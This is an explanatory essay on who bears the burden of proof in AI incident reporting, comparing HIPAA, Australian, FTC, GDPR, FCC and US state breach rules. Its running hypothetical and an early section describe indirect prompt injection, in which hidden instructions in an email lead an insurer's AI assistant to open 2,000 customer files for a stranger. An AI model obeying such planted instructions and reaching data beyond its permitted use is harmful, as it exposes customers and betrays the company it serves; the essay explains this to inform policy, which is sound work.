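# Who should have to prove that an AI incident was harmless before it goes unreported

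## What a reporting duty asks a company to prove

Incident reporting laws require a company to tell a regulator, the people affected or the public when something goes wrong with its products, its systems or the data it holds. Aviation, nuclear power and health care have long had such laws, and legislators in the European Union, California and New York have now passed some for artificial intelligence. The laws differ most over incidents that a company investigates without finding out whether anyone was harmed. Since 2013, HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has presumed a breach in such cases unless the company can show otherwise. Australian privacy law requires a report only after a finding that serious harm is likely. Some other laws list events that a company must report whatever their effect.

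In a hypothetical case, a health insurer gives its claims staff an AI assistant that reads their email, opens customer files and sends messages. An email arrives from outside the company with a hidden instruction to collect customer files and send them to an unfamiliar address. The assistant reads the email and opens the files of 2,000 customers. The insurer's logs record this, but nobody had turned on logging for outgoing messages. When the security team finds the email three weeks later, it cannot establish whether any files left the company.

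*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both AI assistants and the people who use them.

### Prompt injection, misuse and exposure

Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, which it then follows as if its user had given them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection* calls this the indirect form, which can arrive through material such as web pages, documents and emails; in the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the chat. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. These attacks work because a language model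 predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, and has no built-in division between its user's instructions and the material it is reading. David C therefore sees a good chance that this weakness will never be completely fixed, which means that companies using these systems should expect some attacks to succeed.

Misuse is a person's use of an AI system for a purpose that is not permitted, whether or not that person has valid access. A claims handler who asks the assistant for an ex-partner's medical history is misusing it, so misuse does not require an outside attacker.

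Data is exposed if someone without permission could have reached it, whether or not anyone did. The 2,000 files were exposed from the moment the assistant opened them on a stranger's instructions. The insurer does not know whether the stranger received them.

### Four things a law may require someone to prove

A law can require proof that an event happened, that it did harm, that the AI system caused the harm, and that the harm was serious. Definitions of an AI incident vary in how many of these they include. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, requires an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms. The EU's AI Act also requires the harm to be serious. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts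 an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system "is implicated", so a contributor does not have to prove the harm or its cause.

In the insurer's case, the company can prove that the email arrived and that the assistant acted on it and opened the files, but it can neither prove nor disprove that the files left its systems. Whether even the first element, the event, is satisfied therefore depends on how the law defines it. It is satisfied if the event is the opening of the files, but not if it is their disclosure.

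Harm is even harder to establish. The insurer does not know whether the files left. If they did, a customer might suffer identity theft, find that an employer knows about a diagnosis, or notice nothing at all, and any harm could take months to appear. Guidance from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, *Part 4 Notifiable Data Breach (NDB) scheme*, counts physical, psychological, emotional, financial and reputational harm. The OECD's definition also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a leak of medical files could well qualify even if no customer lost money. If the files never left, the insurer had a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

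The company also has to establish cause. Suppose a customer reports identity theft the following spring. The thief may have taken the details through the insurer's assistant, by using a stolen password at the insurer, or from another company. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to attach confidence labels to causal claims in incident records. Such labels work well in a database, where an entry can stay marked as "potential" for years, but a company deciding whether to report needs a yes-or-no answer.

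Prompt injection complicates the question further because the attacker acts through the AI system. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) distinguishes between security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety, which protects outsiders from the system. The insurer's incident involves both, because the attacker turned the assistant against the insurer and the assistant then put the insurer's customers at risk.

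A seriousness threshold can exclude nearly every incident from a reporting duty. An earlier version of New York's AI law, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage. The insurer's lost files would fall far short of that, even if all of them were put up for sale.

### Burden and standard of proof

A party with the burden of proof on a question must produce evidence, and loses on that question if the evidence is inconclusive. American lawyers call the first requirement the burden of production and the risk of losing the burden of persuasion. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) shows how the burden of persuasion can decide a case. Andrew Ondecko had worked as a coal miner for 31 years and claimed benefits for black lung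 disease. The evidence on the two sides was equally strong, and an administrative judge awarded the benefits under the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, which gave ties to the claimant. The Supreme Court held the rule unlawful because federal law put the burden of persuasion on the person seeking the award, so the claimant had to lose a tie.

The judge in the same case also presumed that a miner who had the disease and had worked in the mines for at least ten years had contracted it through the work, unless someone showed otherwise. A presumption of this kind relieves one side of proving a fact and leaves the other side to disprove it. In reporting law, a company's rebuttal is the evidence and reasoning by which it overcomes a presumption and so need not report.

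The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden of proof, sets how convincing the evidence must be. Ordinary civil cases in the United States require a claim to be more likely true than not, and criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Two reporting laws could place the burden on the same company and still produce different results if one required near certainty that no data left the company's systems and the other accepted a reasonable inference.

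Who bears the burden of proof affects the outcome only for an unresolved incident, meaning one whose investigation does not establish whether harm occurred. Most incidents are not of this kind. In the insurer's case, a server record of 2,000 files going to the stranger's address would prove harm, and a record of a filter blocking every outgoing message would show that no customer data escaped, whoever had to supply the proof.

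The company partly controls how many incidents end that way. David C advises operators to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs and every use it makes of other software. With such logs, the insurer might have had an answer within a day.

### Three rules, one incident

Laws set the trigger for a reporting duty in three main ways. Under a presumption rule, a company must report an incident unless it shows that harm or compromise is unlikely. Under a harm-first rule, it must report only once someone has found harm or a specified likelihood of harm. Under a listed-event rule, it must report certain kinds of event whether or not they caused harm.

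Suppose the insurer's investigators put the chance that the files left at 30%. Suppose also that, if the files did leave, each of the 2,000 customers would face an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of serious harm. In that case, the chance that at least one customer would be seriously harmed is 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86%. Multiplying that by the 30% chance that the files left gives an overall chance of about 26% that somebody is seriously harmed.

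Australia has a harm-first rule, and the OAIC reads "likely" as more probable than not. With a 26% chance of harm, the insurer owes no report. A larger leak would not change that, because the chance of harm cannot exceed the 30% chance that the files left at all. The OAIC advises companies that a breach involving very many people is more likely to harm at least one of them, but that reasoning applies only once a breach is reasonably certain. The rule still requires a company with reasonable grounds for suspicion, such as the insurer, to carry out an assessment and take all reasonable steps to finish it within 30 days.

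Under this rule, a company may have to report a breach even when some evidence is missing. OAIC describes an imaginary pharmacy chain whose prescription records were open to the internet for a limited time. The chain knows that someone looked at them a few times but cannot determine who, or whether they kept a copy. Because the records are so sensitive, it concludes that serious harm is likely and notifies its customers. The health insurer, by contrast, does not know whether anyone read its data.

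Under HIPAA's presumption rule, the same 30% leads to the opposite result. The rule's online federal text, eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), requires a company to demonstrate a "low probability" that protected health information, the identifiable health data HIPAA covers, has been compromised. The text gives no percentage, but an insurer would struggle to defend 30% as low, so it would have to report.

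The insurer has one argument left, which is that the presumption never applied. The presumption begins only once someone has acquired, accessed, used or disclosed the data in a way the privacy rules do not permit, and a lawyer might say that the assistant only opened files it had permission to open. Opening them for a stranger was probably not a permitted use, but the presumption does not settle that point. It covers only whether the data was compromised, so someone still has to establish that the rules did not permit what the assistant did.

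A rule that lists reportable events makes the percentages irrelevant if it lists events the company can confirm. If the list includes any prompt injection that leads an AI system to open customer records, the insurer must report as soon as it finds the email. If it includes only the disclosure of customer records to an outsider, the insurer cannot establish whether a reportable event occurred, and the law still needs a burden of proof. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe lists as one option alongside thresholds based on outcomes, system behaviour or breaches of procedure, and consider it unclear which suits AI.

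### Who receives a report

A report may go to a regulator, to the people affected or to the public. A regulator can compare incidents across companies and order repairs. The people affected can watch their bank statements and be wary of strange calls. The public, including investors and people choosing an insurer, can judge how the company looks after its data.

HIPAA sets different terms for notifying individuals, the media and the health secretary. According to eCFR, a company must notify every affected person within 60 days of discovering a breach, however few they are. If the breach involves more than 500 residents of one state, the company must also tell prominent media outlets there. It must notify the health secretary at the same time as the individuals if the breach involves 500 or more people, and after the end of the year if it involves fewer. All of these duties depend on the same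 finding, that a breach occurred. Australia likewise applies a single threshold for notifying its Commissioner and the individuals at risk.

There is a good case for separating reports to an authority from notices to customers. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, so an authority that hears only about harmful incidents would miss most of those it could learn from. Two thousand customers who get a letter about files that probably never left the company can do much less with that information. A low threshold has drawbacks for the authority too, since Wei and Heim also warn that too many reports of doubtful value can overwhelm a reporting system.

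Disclosure to investors follows another test. US public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they determine that it is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Losing 2,000 medical files could matter greatly to the patients but barely affect the share price.

### Who decides that no report is due

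The company itself usually decides whether an incident must be reported. If it concludes that no report is due, it in effect grants itself a waiver, and outsiders usually never learn that there was a decision to make. OAIC's guidance includes a hypothetical insurance company that discovers a hacker accessed 500 customer records more than a year earlier. An outside consultant finds no trace of the data online and judges the encryption on the card numbers strong enough. The company decides that serious harm is unlikely and that it need not notify its customers or the Commissioner, though it writes to the customers anyway as a courtesy. Its reasoning may be sound, but OAIC only recommends that companies document such an assessment.

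HIPAA's burden of proof is firmer, but its breach rule does not require a company that decides against reporting to send its risk assessment to the regulator. Ondecko's claim had an opposing party, and a judge weighed the evidence. The insurer would weigh its own evidence and would have to defend its conclusion only if somebody later asked.

Some evidence suggests that companies interpret their reporting duties narrowly when they can. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari of state breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report thefts in which the thief took both the encrypted data and the key needed to read it. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Complaints are an indirect measure of harm, and companies that relied on the exemption may have complied with the letter of the law. A regulator that saw only the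 filed reports could not have counted the unreported thefts.

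## The case for presuming harm until the company disproves it

Regulators adopted HIPAA's presumption partly because they thought some companies were interpreting their reporting duty too narrowly. Congress created the duty in the HITECH Act of 2009, which defined a breach as an unauthorized acquisition, access, use or disclosure of protected health information that "compromises the security or privacy" of that information. The Act did not define "compromises" and gave the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) 180 days to write the detailed rules. HHS has since given the word two different meanings.

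### How HIPAA changed sides

HHS (2009), in its interim rule, took "compromises" to mean "poses a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm to the individual". Many commenters had asked for such a threshold. They pointed out that many state laws already had one, and warned that many notices about harmless incidents would panic some patients and lead others to ignore the letters. HHS gave the example of a hospital that wrongly reveals a patient's name and the fact that he received services there. This breaks the privacy rules but may not create a significant risk. If the hospital also reveals that he was treated for cancer, the incident is more likely to be a reportable breach.

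Within weeks, six members of the House of Representatives objected in a letter, arguing that the Act implied no harm standard and that the House had considered and rejected one during drafting (Bloomberg Law, *New HIPAA Regulations*, 2013). HHS sent a final breach rule to the White House budget office for approval and then withdrew it in 2010 (Bloomberg BNA, 2013).

The final version came in January 2013 as part of the Omnibus Rule. HHS (2013) presumed every impermissible use or disclosure to be a breach unless the company demonstrated a low probability that the information had been compromised. It adopted this presumption although roughly 60 of the about 70 comments on the harm test supported the test, including those from health care providers, insurers and professional associations. About 10 opposed it, mainly from members of Congress and consumer groups.

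In the rule's preamble, HHS explained that it made the change because some companies may have understood the harm test as a much higher threshold than it had intended. Commenters had also found the default unclear, since the 2009 text could mean "notify unless you can rule out a significant risk" or "notify only if you find one". HHS resolved this ambiguity with an express presumption. It also accepted that harm to an individual was too subjective a test and that companies would apply it inconsistently.

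For that last reason, HHS changed not only the default but also what a company has to assess, which is now what happened to the information instead of what might happen to the patient. The idea came from commenters who disliked the harm test but did not want to require a notice after every mistake. They also proposed four factors for judging whether information was compromised, and HHS adopted many of them.

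HHS rejected some critics' call for a bright-line rule requiring notice after every impermissible use or disclosure. It thought such a rule would be extremely burdensome and costly, and would cause the same anxiety and apathy that the harm test's supporters feared. It also rejected a suggestion that companies be required to hire an independent organization to assess each incident.

The burden of proof may have moved less than the new wording suggests. HHS said the interim rule already required a company to show that there was no significant risk, and the clause placing the burden of proof on the company was already there in 2009. But Bloomberg Law described the same rule as requiring notice only if there was evidence of a significant risk, which would mean an incident was presumed harmless until evidence showed otherwise. If specialist lawyers could read the rule that way, HHS had good reason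 to state the presumption explicitly.

Lawyers disagreed about how much would change in practice. Kirk Nahra of Wiley Rein told Bloomberg BNA that the new test would probably have little effect on when companies gave notice. Reece Hirsch of Morgan, Lewis & Bockius thought it was more concrete and harder to evade, and explained that HHS had worried about companies abusing the discretion the old test gave them. Lisa Sotto of Hunton & Williams complained of a "significant administrative burden", because companies would have to formally assess even incidents they did not think required notice. Inside Privacy (2013), a legal blog, expected many more notices, which it thought HHS wanted, and later breach counts can partly test that prediction.

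### From an impermissible use to a notice

The process starts with a use or disclosure that HIPAA's Privacy Rule does not permit. HHS explained in 2009 that weak security or poor staff training does not start the process by itself, although either may lead to a disclosure that does. An employee who uses more of a patient's record than the task requires may also start it.

The company then checks whether the information was "unsecured". Information is exempt if the company had encrypted or destroyed it by methods that HHS specifies, according to the department's online summary, *Breach Notification Rule*. The encryption exemption applies only if the key was not also breached, Bloomberg Law notes, so HIPAA does not have the loophole that Kesari studied in state laws.

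Three exceptions come from the HITECH Act. The first covers a staff member who opens a record unintentionally, in good faith and within the scope of their authority. The second covers an inadvertent disclosure between two people at the same organization who are both authorized to see health information. Neither applies if someone then uses or discloses the information impermissibly, and HHS said that the good-faith exception does not protect employees who snoop. The third applies when the company believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have retained the information. For example, there is no breach if a nurse hands a patient someone else's discharge papers and takes them back before the patient could have read them. The company has the burden of proving that an exception applies and must document why.

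If no exception applies, the presumption takes effect, and the company can rebut it only with a risk assessment that covers at least four factors.

The first is the nature and extent of the information, including how easily someone could identify the patients. A list of names, addresses and hospital numbers identifies them immediately. A list of discharge dates and diagnoses may also identify them, depending on how specific the diagnoses are and how small the community is.

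The second factor is who used or received the information. The risk is lower if the recipient has a legal duty to protect it, as another hospital would, and higher if the recipient can work out whose information it is. For example, an employer that receives treatment dates without names could match them to its absence records.

Next, the company investigates whether anyone acquired or viewed the information, or only had the opportunity to. In an example from HHS, a company recovers a stolen laptop, and forensic analysis shows that nobody opened the files.

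The last factor is how much the company has reduced the risk, for instance by getting the recipient to confirm that it destroyed the information. Such an assurance is more reliable from another health care provider than from some other third parties.

The company has to weigh these factors together, and the rule gives no formula for doing so. Harm still plays some part in the test. The law firm Verrill saw some of the old standard in the first factor, since a prescription for vitamin D may still count as low risk (*HHS Makes Significant Changes to HIPAA Breach Notification Rules*, 2013). HHS's preamble supports that reading, explaining that the sensitivity of the information matters because it helps a company judge whether a recipient could use it against the patient.

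A company that decides not to notify must keep records of the assessment or exception it relies on. Section 164.414 of the rule puts the burden on the company to prove either that it made all the required notifications or that the incident was not a breach. A company may also notify without doing the assessment.

The 60-day limit for notifying patients runs from the discovery of the incident, even if the company does not yet know whether the incident counts as a breach. HHS rejected requests from some commenters to start the clock only once an investigation had confirmed a breach, and from others to allow 120 days. An incident counts as discovered when any employee or agent, other than the person responsible, learns of it or would have learned of it with reasonable diligence. *Into the Breach*, a slide presentation by a lawyer named Williams, gives an example in which an employee learns of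 a breach on October 3 but tells the privacy officer only on November 15. The last day for notice is December 2, which leaves the privacy officer 17 days.

The company keeps a log of breaches affecting fewer than 500 people and has until 60 days after the end of the calendar year to report them to HHS.

### A misdirected fax and an opened letter

HHS gave an example of how a company might rebut the presumption. A clinic faxes a patient's test results to the wrong doctor's office, and the doctor there calls to report the mistake and confirms that the fax has been destroyed.

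The results carry the patient's name, so the first factor counts against the clinic. The third does too, because the doctor saw at least enough to recognize the mistake. But the doctor has a professional duty of confidentiality and no obvious interest in the results, and the clinic can reasonably rely on another provider's assurance that the fax is gone. HHS thought such a clinic may be able to show a low probability that the data was compromised. If it did, it would write up its assessment and notify nobody. A company can overcome the presumption even when an outsider has seen the data, if it knows who the outsider was and what happened to the data.

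Suppose the clinic mails the same results to a stranger, who opens the envelope and calls to report the error. HHS concluded in a similar case that the recipient had viewed and acquired the information, since she had to read some of it to realize it was not meant for her. She has no duty under HIPAA to protect it, and the clinic cannot rely on her word as readily as on a doctor's. HHS did not decide the final outcome, but the clinic would have difficulty showing a low probability of compromise. It should write to the patient within 60 days of discovering the mistake and enter the breach in its annual log. If the post office had returned the envelope unopened, the exception for information the recipient could not have retained would have applied, and the clinic would not have had to give notice.

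In both cases the clinic can ask a cooperative recipient what happened. The health insurer whose AI assistant opened 2,000 files can't, because it doesn't know who was behind the email. The files identify the customers, and the insurer has no assurance that the data was destroyed and no record showing that nothing was sent. If HIPAA's presumption applies, the insurer has almost no evidence to rebut it.

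### What other presumptions presume

Other regulators presume different things from different facts. The *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2009), from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers companies outside HIPAA that offer people online health records. It defines a breach as the unauthorized *acquisition* of data, meaning that someone viewed or read it. The FTC uses *access* to mean only the opportunity to view the data, which is close to exposure. After unauthorized access, the rule presumes acquisition unless the company has "reliable evidence" that nobody acquired the data or reasonably could have.

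The FTC's examples show how hard the presumption is to rebut. If an employee opens a record by accident, the company can rebut it if the employee reports the mistake and affirms that they neither read nor shared the data, and a reasonable investigation supports that account. If a health record has been sitting on an obscure public web page, the company would probably need forensic evidence that nobody viewed the page. If an employee emails a record to hundreds of people and immediately recalls the message, the FTC thinks it highly unlikely that the company can rebut the presumption.

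The FTC later extended this approach to finance. The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) proposed that financial institutions report an event if they determined that customer data had been misused or was reasonably likely to be, and if at least 1,000 consumers were affected. This was a harm-first rule, or close to one. The final version, the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023), requires a report to the FTC whenever someone acquires the unencrypted data of 500 or more consumers without authorization. The law firm Honigman notes that the FTC dropped the misuse condition and added a presumption of acquisition, which "reliable evidence" can again rebut. Another firm, Alston & Bird, says the presumption is consistent with HIPAA but not with state breach laws.

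The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes close to presuming harm. Article 33 requires a company to notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. Under Recital 85, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, the company must demonstrate that the risk is unlikely. This presumption applies only to reports to the authority, and the European Commission has proposed raising the threshold for those reports. Article 34 requires a company to tell the people affected only if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them, so that duty does not presume harm.

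The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, adopted a presumption of harm to customers in its 2023 breach order. After a breach, a phone company must tell its customers unless it can reasonably determine that they are not reasonably likely to be harmed. The order also extended the older rules, which protected calling records and similar data, to personal information such as Social Security numbers and login credentials (Warner Norcross + Judd, *Sixth Circuit Upholds FCC’s 2024 Data Breach Reporting Rules*, 2025).

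Industry groups challenged the order, and a panel of the Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld it 2–1 in August 2025. On July 31, 2026, the full court agreed to rehear the case, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so the order could still be overturned. A central issue is whether the Communications Act gives the FCC power over how phone companies report breaches of personal data. A ruling against the FCC on that ground would therefore be little evidence of whether presuming harm is a good idea.

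| Rule | What starts the presumption | What the rule presumes | How a company rebuts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | A use or disclosure that the Privacy Rule does not permit | Compromise of the data | A risk assessment showing a low probability of compromise |
| FTC health breach and Safeguards rules | Unauthorized access to unsecured or unencrypted data | Acquisition of the data | Reliable evidence that nobody acquired the data or reasonably could have |
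| GDPR Article 33 | A personal data breach | A risk to people's rights and freedoms | A demonstration that such a risk is unlikely |
| FCC breach order | A breach of customer data | Harm to customers | A reasonable determination that harm is not reasonably likely |

These differences matter most when a company knows that someone took data but considers the data harmless. Suppose a thief copies a list of customers' first names and last login dates. Under the GDPR or the FCC order, the company could argue that the list poses no real risk. That argument would not rebut the FTC's presumption, because the thief plainly acquired the data. HIPAA falls in between, since the company can point to the nature of the data but has to overcome the other three factors. None of the rules presumes that the event in the table's second column occurred, so a company that has found no breach has nothing to rebut.

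### The argument from control of the evidence

The first argument for all these presumptions is that the company holds most of the evidence about an incident. Patients do not know that a laptop is missing. A regulator would have to learn of the loss and then ask the company for its records. The FTC relied on this point when it said the company was in the best position to determine whether anyone had acquired the data.

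Supporters of the harm test drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They told HHS that companies should decide whether a breach had occurred because companies knew enough about the incident to judge its likely effects. Control of the evidence is a good reason to make the company investigate, but it does not settle what should happen if the investigation fails. The company may also lack some of the evidence. Only the thief knows whether he looked at the files on a stolen laptop, and a hospital may depend on a contractor for its logs. HIPAA places the same burden of proof on contractors and requires them to pass on what they know about a breach, but it cannot make a thief do the same. A defender of the presumption would reply that the company need only be better placed than the patient to find out what happened, and that only the company could have encrypted the laptop.

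The company also benefits from staying silent. A notice costs money and may drive customers away. Under HIPAA, HHS also publishes large breaches on a website that lawyers call the "Wall of Shame" and, according to Williams, usually opens a compliance review. A company can avoid all this by deciding that a borderline case does not need to be reported.

A company that wrongly withholds a notice may face penalties if the truth comes out, so some companies will prefer to send letters they do not strictly owe. A more serious objection is that a presumption still lets the biased party decide. A company that would have talked itself into "no significant risk" in 2009 can talk itself into "low probability of compromise" today. Consumer groups raised this objection against the FTC's rule, warning that companies could too easily claim that access had not led to acquisition. HHS thought that the burden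 of proof and the duty to document gave companies enough incentive to assess incidents diligently. That seems right only if companies expect someone to read the documents, so the presumption's strength depends on enforcement.

The third step in the argument concerns missing evidence. Suppose two insurers suffer the same attack and lose the same files, but only one kept logs of outgoing messages that show the files left. If companies must report only when there is evidence of harm, the insurer that kept logs has to report and the careless one may not have to. That is perverse. It seems fairer that a company should not escape a duty because it failed to keep the records that would have shown whether the duty applied.

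But the gap in the records may not be the company's fault. An attacker may have deleted the logs, for example. A false alarm also harms patients, who had no part in the failure. If there is a 30% chance that the insurer's files left its systems, then in seven out of ten such cases customers would receive a worrying letter about files that never left. A legislature could instead penalize companies directly for missing records. HIPAA's Security Rule already requires companies to record activity in systems that hold electronic health information, and HHS can enforce that requirement without anyone writing to patients. This is probably the best alternative to a presumption, but a regulator first has to find out that logs are missing, and the company's own breach report is one of the main ways it might do so.

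Finally, putting the burden of proof on companies should encourage them to keep better records. The FTC wanted its standard to give companies an incentive to protect health information, and the insurer's case shows how such an incentive could work. Suppose the insurer obeys the law and complete logs would always reveal whether the files had left. Under a presumption rule, it must report every incident of this kind if it has no logs, but only 30% if it has them. Under the Australian harm-first rule, with the same risk of harm to each customer as before, it reports none without logs and 30% with them. Better logging therefore reduces the number of reports under the presumption rule but increases it under the Australian rule.

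But the incentive may not produce better logs. A company can also avoid the duty by encrypting its data, or it may respond with paperwork. Sotto's complaint about formal assessments for trivial incidents suggests that some of the effort goes into memos defending a decision, which add nothing to what the company knows about where the data went.

Poor records also make it harder to notice an incident. The insurer had to report only because its logs showed the assistant opening the files. Without those logs, it might never have learned of an impermissible use, and no one would have applied the presumption. To prevent this, HIPAA treats a breach as discovered once reasonable diligence would have revealed it, but HHS can apply that clause only to breaches that someone eventually finds.

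## The case for requiring signs of harm first

A presumption rule would require the health insurer to write to 2,000 customers about files that may never have left the company, while a harm-first rule like Australia's would not. Supporters of harm-first rules defend that result as useful and fair.

### Useful letters and fair accusations

A breach notice helps people most when they can act on it. OAIC explains that a notice under Australia's harm-first scheme must describe the breach, name the kinds of information involved and recommend steps to take. A customer whose card number has leaked can ask the bank for a new one. The insurer could tell its customers only that a stranger may have their medical files, and they can't change their medical history. If such notices became common, people might also stop reading them.

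This argument is weaker for people in unusual danger. A customer hiding from a violent ex-partner may want to know about even a 30% chance that a stranger has her address. Australia's test can cover her, because it requires a report if serious harm is likely for even one person. But it does so only if the company knows about her situation, and the OAIC does not generally expect companies to make outside inquiries about each individual.

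Supporters also think it is unfair to make a company announce a breach that may not have happened. Customers may read the notice as an admission, and lawyers may use it as the basis for a lawsuit. In court, the person making a claim usually has to prove it, as the miner Andrew Ondecko had to. But the insurer would be stating what it knows. Its report would not be a finding of fault, and a customer who sued would still have to prove the case. The objection is stronger against a public notice than against a confidential report to a regulator.

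It is also hard to prove that files were not taken. Investigators might find a server record, a ransom demand or an advertisement on a criminal forum if the files left the insurer's systems, but there may be nothing to find if they didn't. A presumption can therefore force an honest company to report because investigators cannot rule out a theft. HIPAA's "low probability" standard reduces this problem, and good logs can sometimes show that nothing left. The argument is strongest for a company that kept proper records and still cannot tell what happened.

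Investigations also take time, as the law firm Taft notes in *SEC Proposes New Current and Periodic Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules*. A letter sent in the first week may go to the wrong people or leave out the worst of the damage. This is a reason for a later deadline, which a presumption rule can also have, but it does not settle what should happen when the investigation ends without an answer.

### Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme

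Australia's scheme has applied since February 2018. It covers federal agencies, most businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million, private health providers of any size and several other groups.

A company first establishes whether there has been a data breach, meaning that personal information was lost, or was accessed or disclosed without authorization. A claims handler who used the insurer's AI assistant to browse customer records without a legitimate purpose would cause a breach, because that is unauthorized access. A loss counts only if someone is likely to get at the information, so a company that remotely wipes a lost phone before anyone could have opened it has nothing to report.

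The company then considers whether "a reasonable person would conclude" that the access or disclosure was likely to result in serious harm to any of the people concerned (Australian Parliament, 2017). OAIC explains that this person is in the company's position, not the customer's, and knows whatever the company could learn through reasonable inquiries. The company therefore cannot rely on sincere optimism or on ignorance of facts it chose not to look up. It has to weigh how sensitive the information is, whether it was encrypted and how likely someone is to break the encryption, who has the data, and whether they are likely to intend harm.

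A company can infer, without direct evidence, that harm is more likely than not. In one of OAIC's examples, a government employee copies the records of 2,000 staff onto an unencrypted memory stick and loses it. Nobody knows whether anyone has found it. The department concludes that someone is likely to read it and that, because the records include tax file numbers and some health details, at least one person is likely to suffer serious harm. It notifies the staff. A harm-first rule can therefore require a report of an unresolved incident if the circumstances make harm likely enough.

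The insurer avoids the duty only because its investigators put the chance that the files left at 30%. If they had put it above about 58% and kept the same assumptions about what would happen next, the overall chance of serious harm would have passed 50%. Without logs, the investigators have little basis for choosing between 30% and 60%, and a company that would rather not report has a reason to prefer the lower figure. OAIC also says the risk may be higher when an outsider appears to target particular people's information, and the email in this case asked for customer files.

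A company can also remove the duty to notify by acting quickly. OAIC describes a claims manager that emails the names, birth dates and injury details of 200 workers to the wrong client. One of the client's employees opens the file. The client confirms in writing that it has deleted every copy, and the employee promises not to reveal the contents. Because the claims manager also has a contract with the client, it concludes that serious harm is no longer likely and notifies nobody. HIPAA would probably allow this too, as it may for the misdirected fax. The insurer cannot use this exception because it has no one to ask.

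The Australian Parliament's *Privacy Amendment (Notifiable Data Breaches) Act 2017* (2017) requires a company to notify the Commissioner and the people at risk as soon as practicable once it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that a reportable breach has happened. The company may reach that point during the 30-day assessment or at its end. The Act sets no fixed number of days for the notification that follows.

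A company may notify only the people at risk. In another of the OAIC's examples, malicious software on a retailer's website captures card details during purchases and also gives the attacker basic account details for every customer. The retailer has to notify only the customers who bought something while the software was running, and they can protect themselves by calling their bank.

OAIC received 1,205 data breach notifications in 2025, up 8% from 1,112 in 2024 and the most in any year so far, according to its *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*. Malicious or criminal activity caused 716 of them. Health service providers sent 225, more than any other sector. In October 2026, OAIC (2026) announced that reports were still rising, including those of large-scale breaches. Breaches affecting more than a million people rose from 4 to 11, according to San Jose (2026)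 in *Mega breaches nearly triple as health sector tops Australia’s data breach count*.

These figures show that a harm-first rule can still produce a steady flow of reports, but not how many reports it prevents, because a company that assesses a breach and decides against notifying does not have to tell OAIC. Some reports also arrive late. According to Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026), the security firm Adaca analyzed nearly 4,800 notifications and found that 18.6% of those in the first half of 2026 took more than 30 days, down from 27.4% in 2024. Government bodies took 108 days on average.

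### Harm tests in US state laws

All 50 US states have breach notification laws, but they treat harm differently. Some have no harm test, some excuse a company from giving notice if it finds harm unlikely, and others require notice only after a finding that someone has misused the data or probably will. The table gives five examples, assuming a breach as the state defines it has already occurred.

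| State | When a company must notify residents | If it cannot tell whether harm or misuse is likely |
|---|---|---|
| California | Whenever someone's unencrypted data was "acquired by an unauthorized person", or the company reasonably believes so | It must notify, because harm is irrelevant |
| Arkansas | Unless a reasonable investigation finds "no reasonable likelihood of harm to customers" | It must notify |
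| Colorado | Unless an investigation finds that misuse "has not occurred and is not reasonably likely to occur" | It must notify |
| Florida | Unless the company investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably finds that the breach "has not and will not likely" cause financial harm | It must notify |
| Idaho | If an investigation finds that misuse "has occurred or is reasonably likely to occur" | It need not notify |

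In Arkansas, Colorado and Florida, the breach itself creates the duty to notify, and the company escapes that duty only by making a finding in its own favor. An inconclusive investigation produces no such finding, so the duty remains. These laws are therefore presumption rules, although they mention harm and lawyers often describe them as harm tests. Davis Wright Tremaine, for example, lists Florida's exception under the heading "Risk of Harm Threshold". The Colorado and Idaho tests both concern misuse, but a company whose investigation is inconclusive has to give notice in Colorado and not in Idaho.

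The wording of the required finding also makes Florida's presumption easier to rebut than Arkansas's. A company that estimated a 26% chance of harm, as the insurer did, could hardly claim "no reasonable likelihood of harm" in Arkansas. In Florida it might argue that harm at 26% is not likely, and so avoid writing to its customers.

Florida also counts only identity theft and other financial harm. Its law covers medical histories and diagnoses, but a company could decide that a leaked diagnosis will embarrass a patient without costing them money, and so not notify them. Australia's test includes psychological and reputational harm, so the company might have to report the same leak there.

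The definition of a breach may settle whether notice is required before anyone considers harm. California, Arkansas, Colorado and Idaho all define a breach as an *acquisition* of data. The insurer thinks it more likely than not that the files never left, so it could argue that it does not reasonably believe anyone acquired them. Florida once used the same trigger. The Florida Senate's *Breach of security concerning confidential personal information in third-party possession* (2010) required notice to residents whose data someone had acquired, or whose data the company reasonably believed someone had acquired. The current law, the Florida Senate's *Security of confidential personal information* (2022), refers to unauthorized *access* instead.

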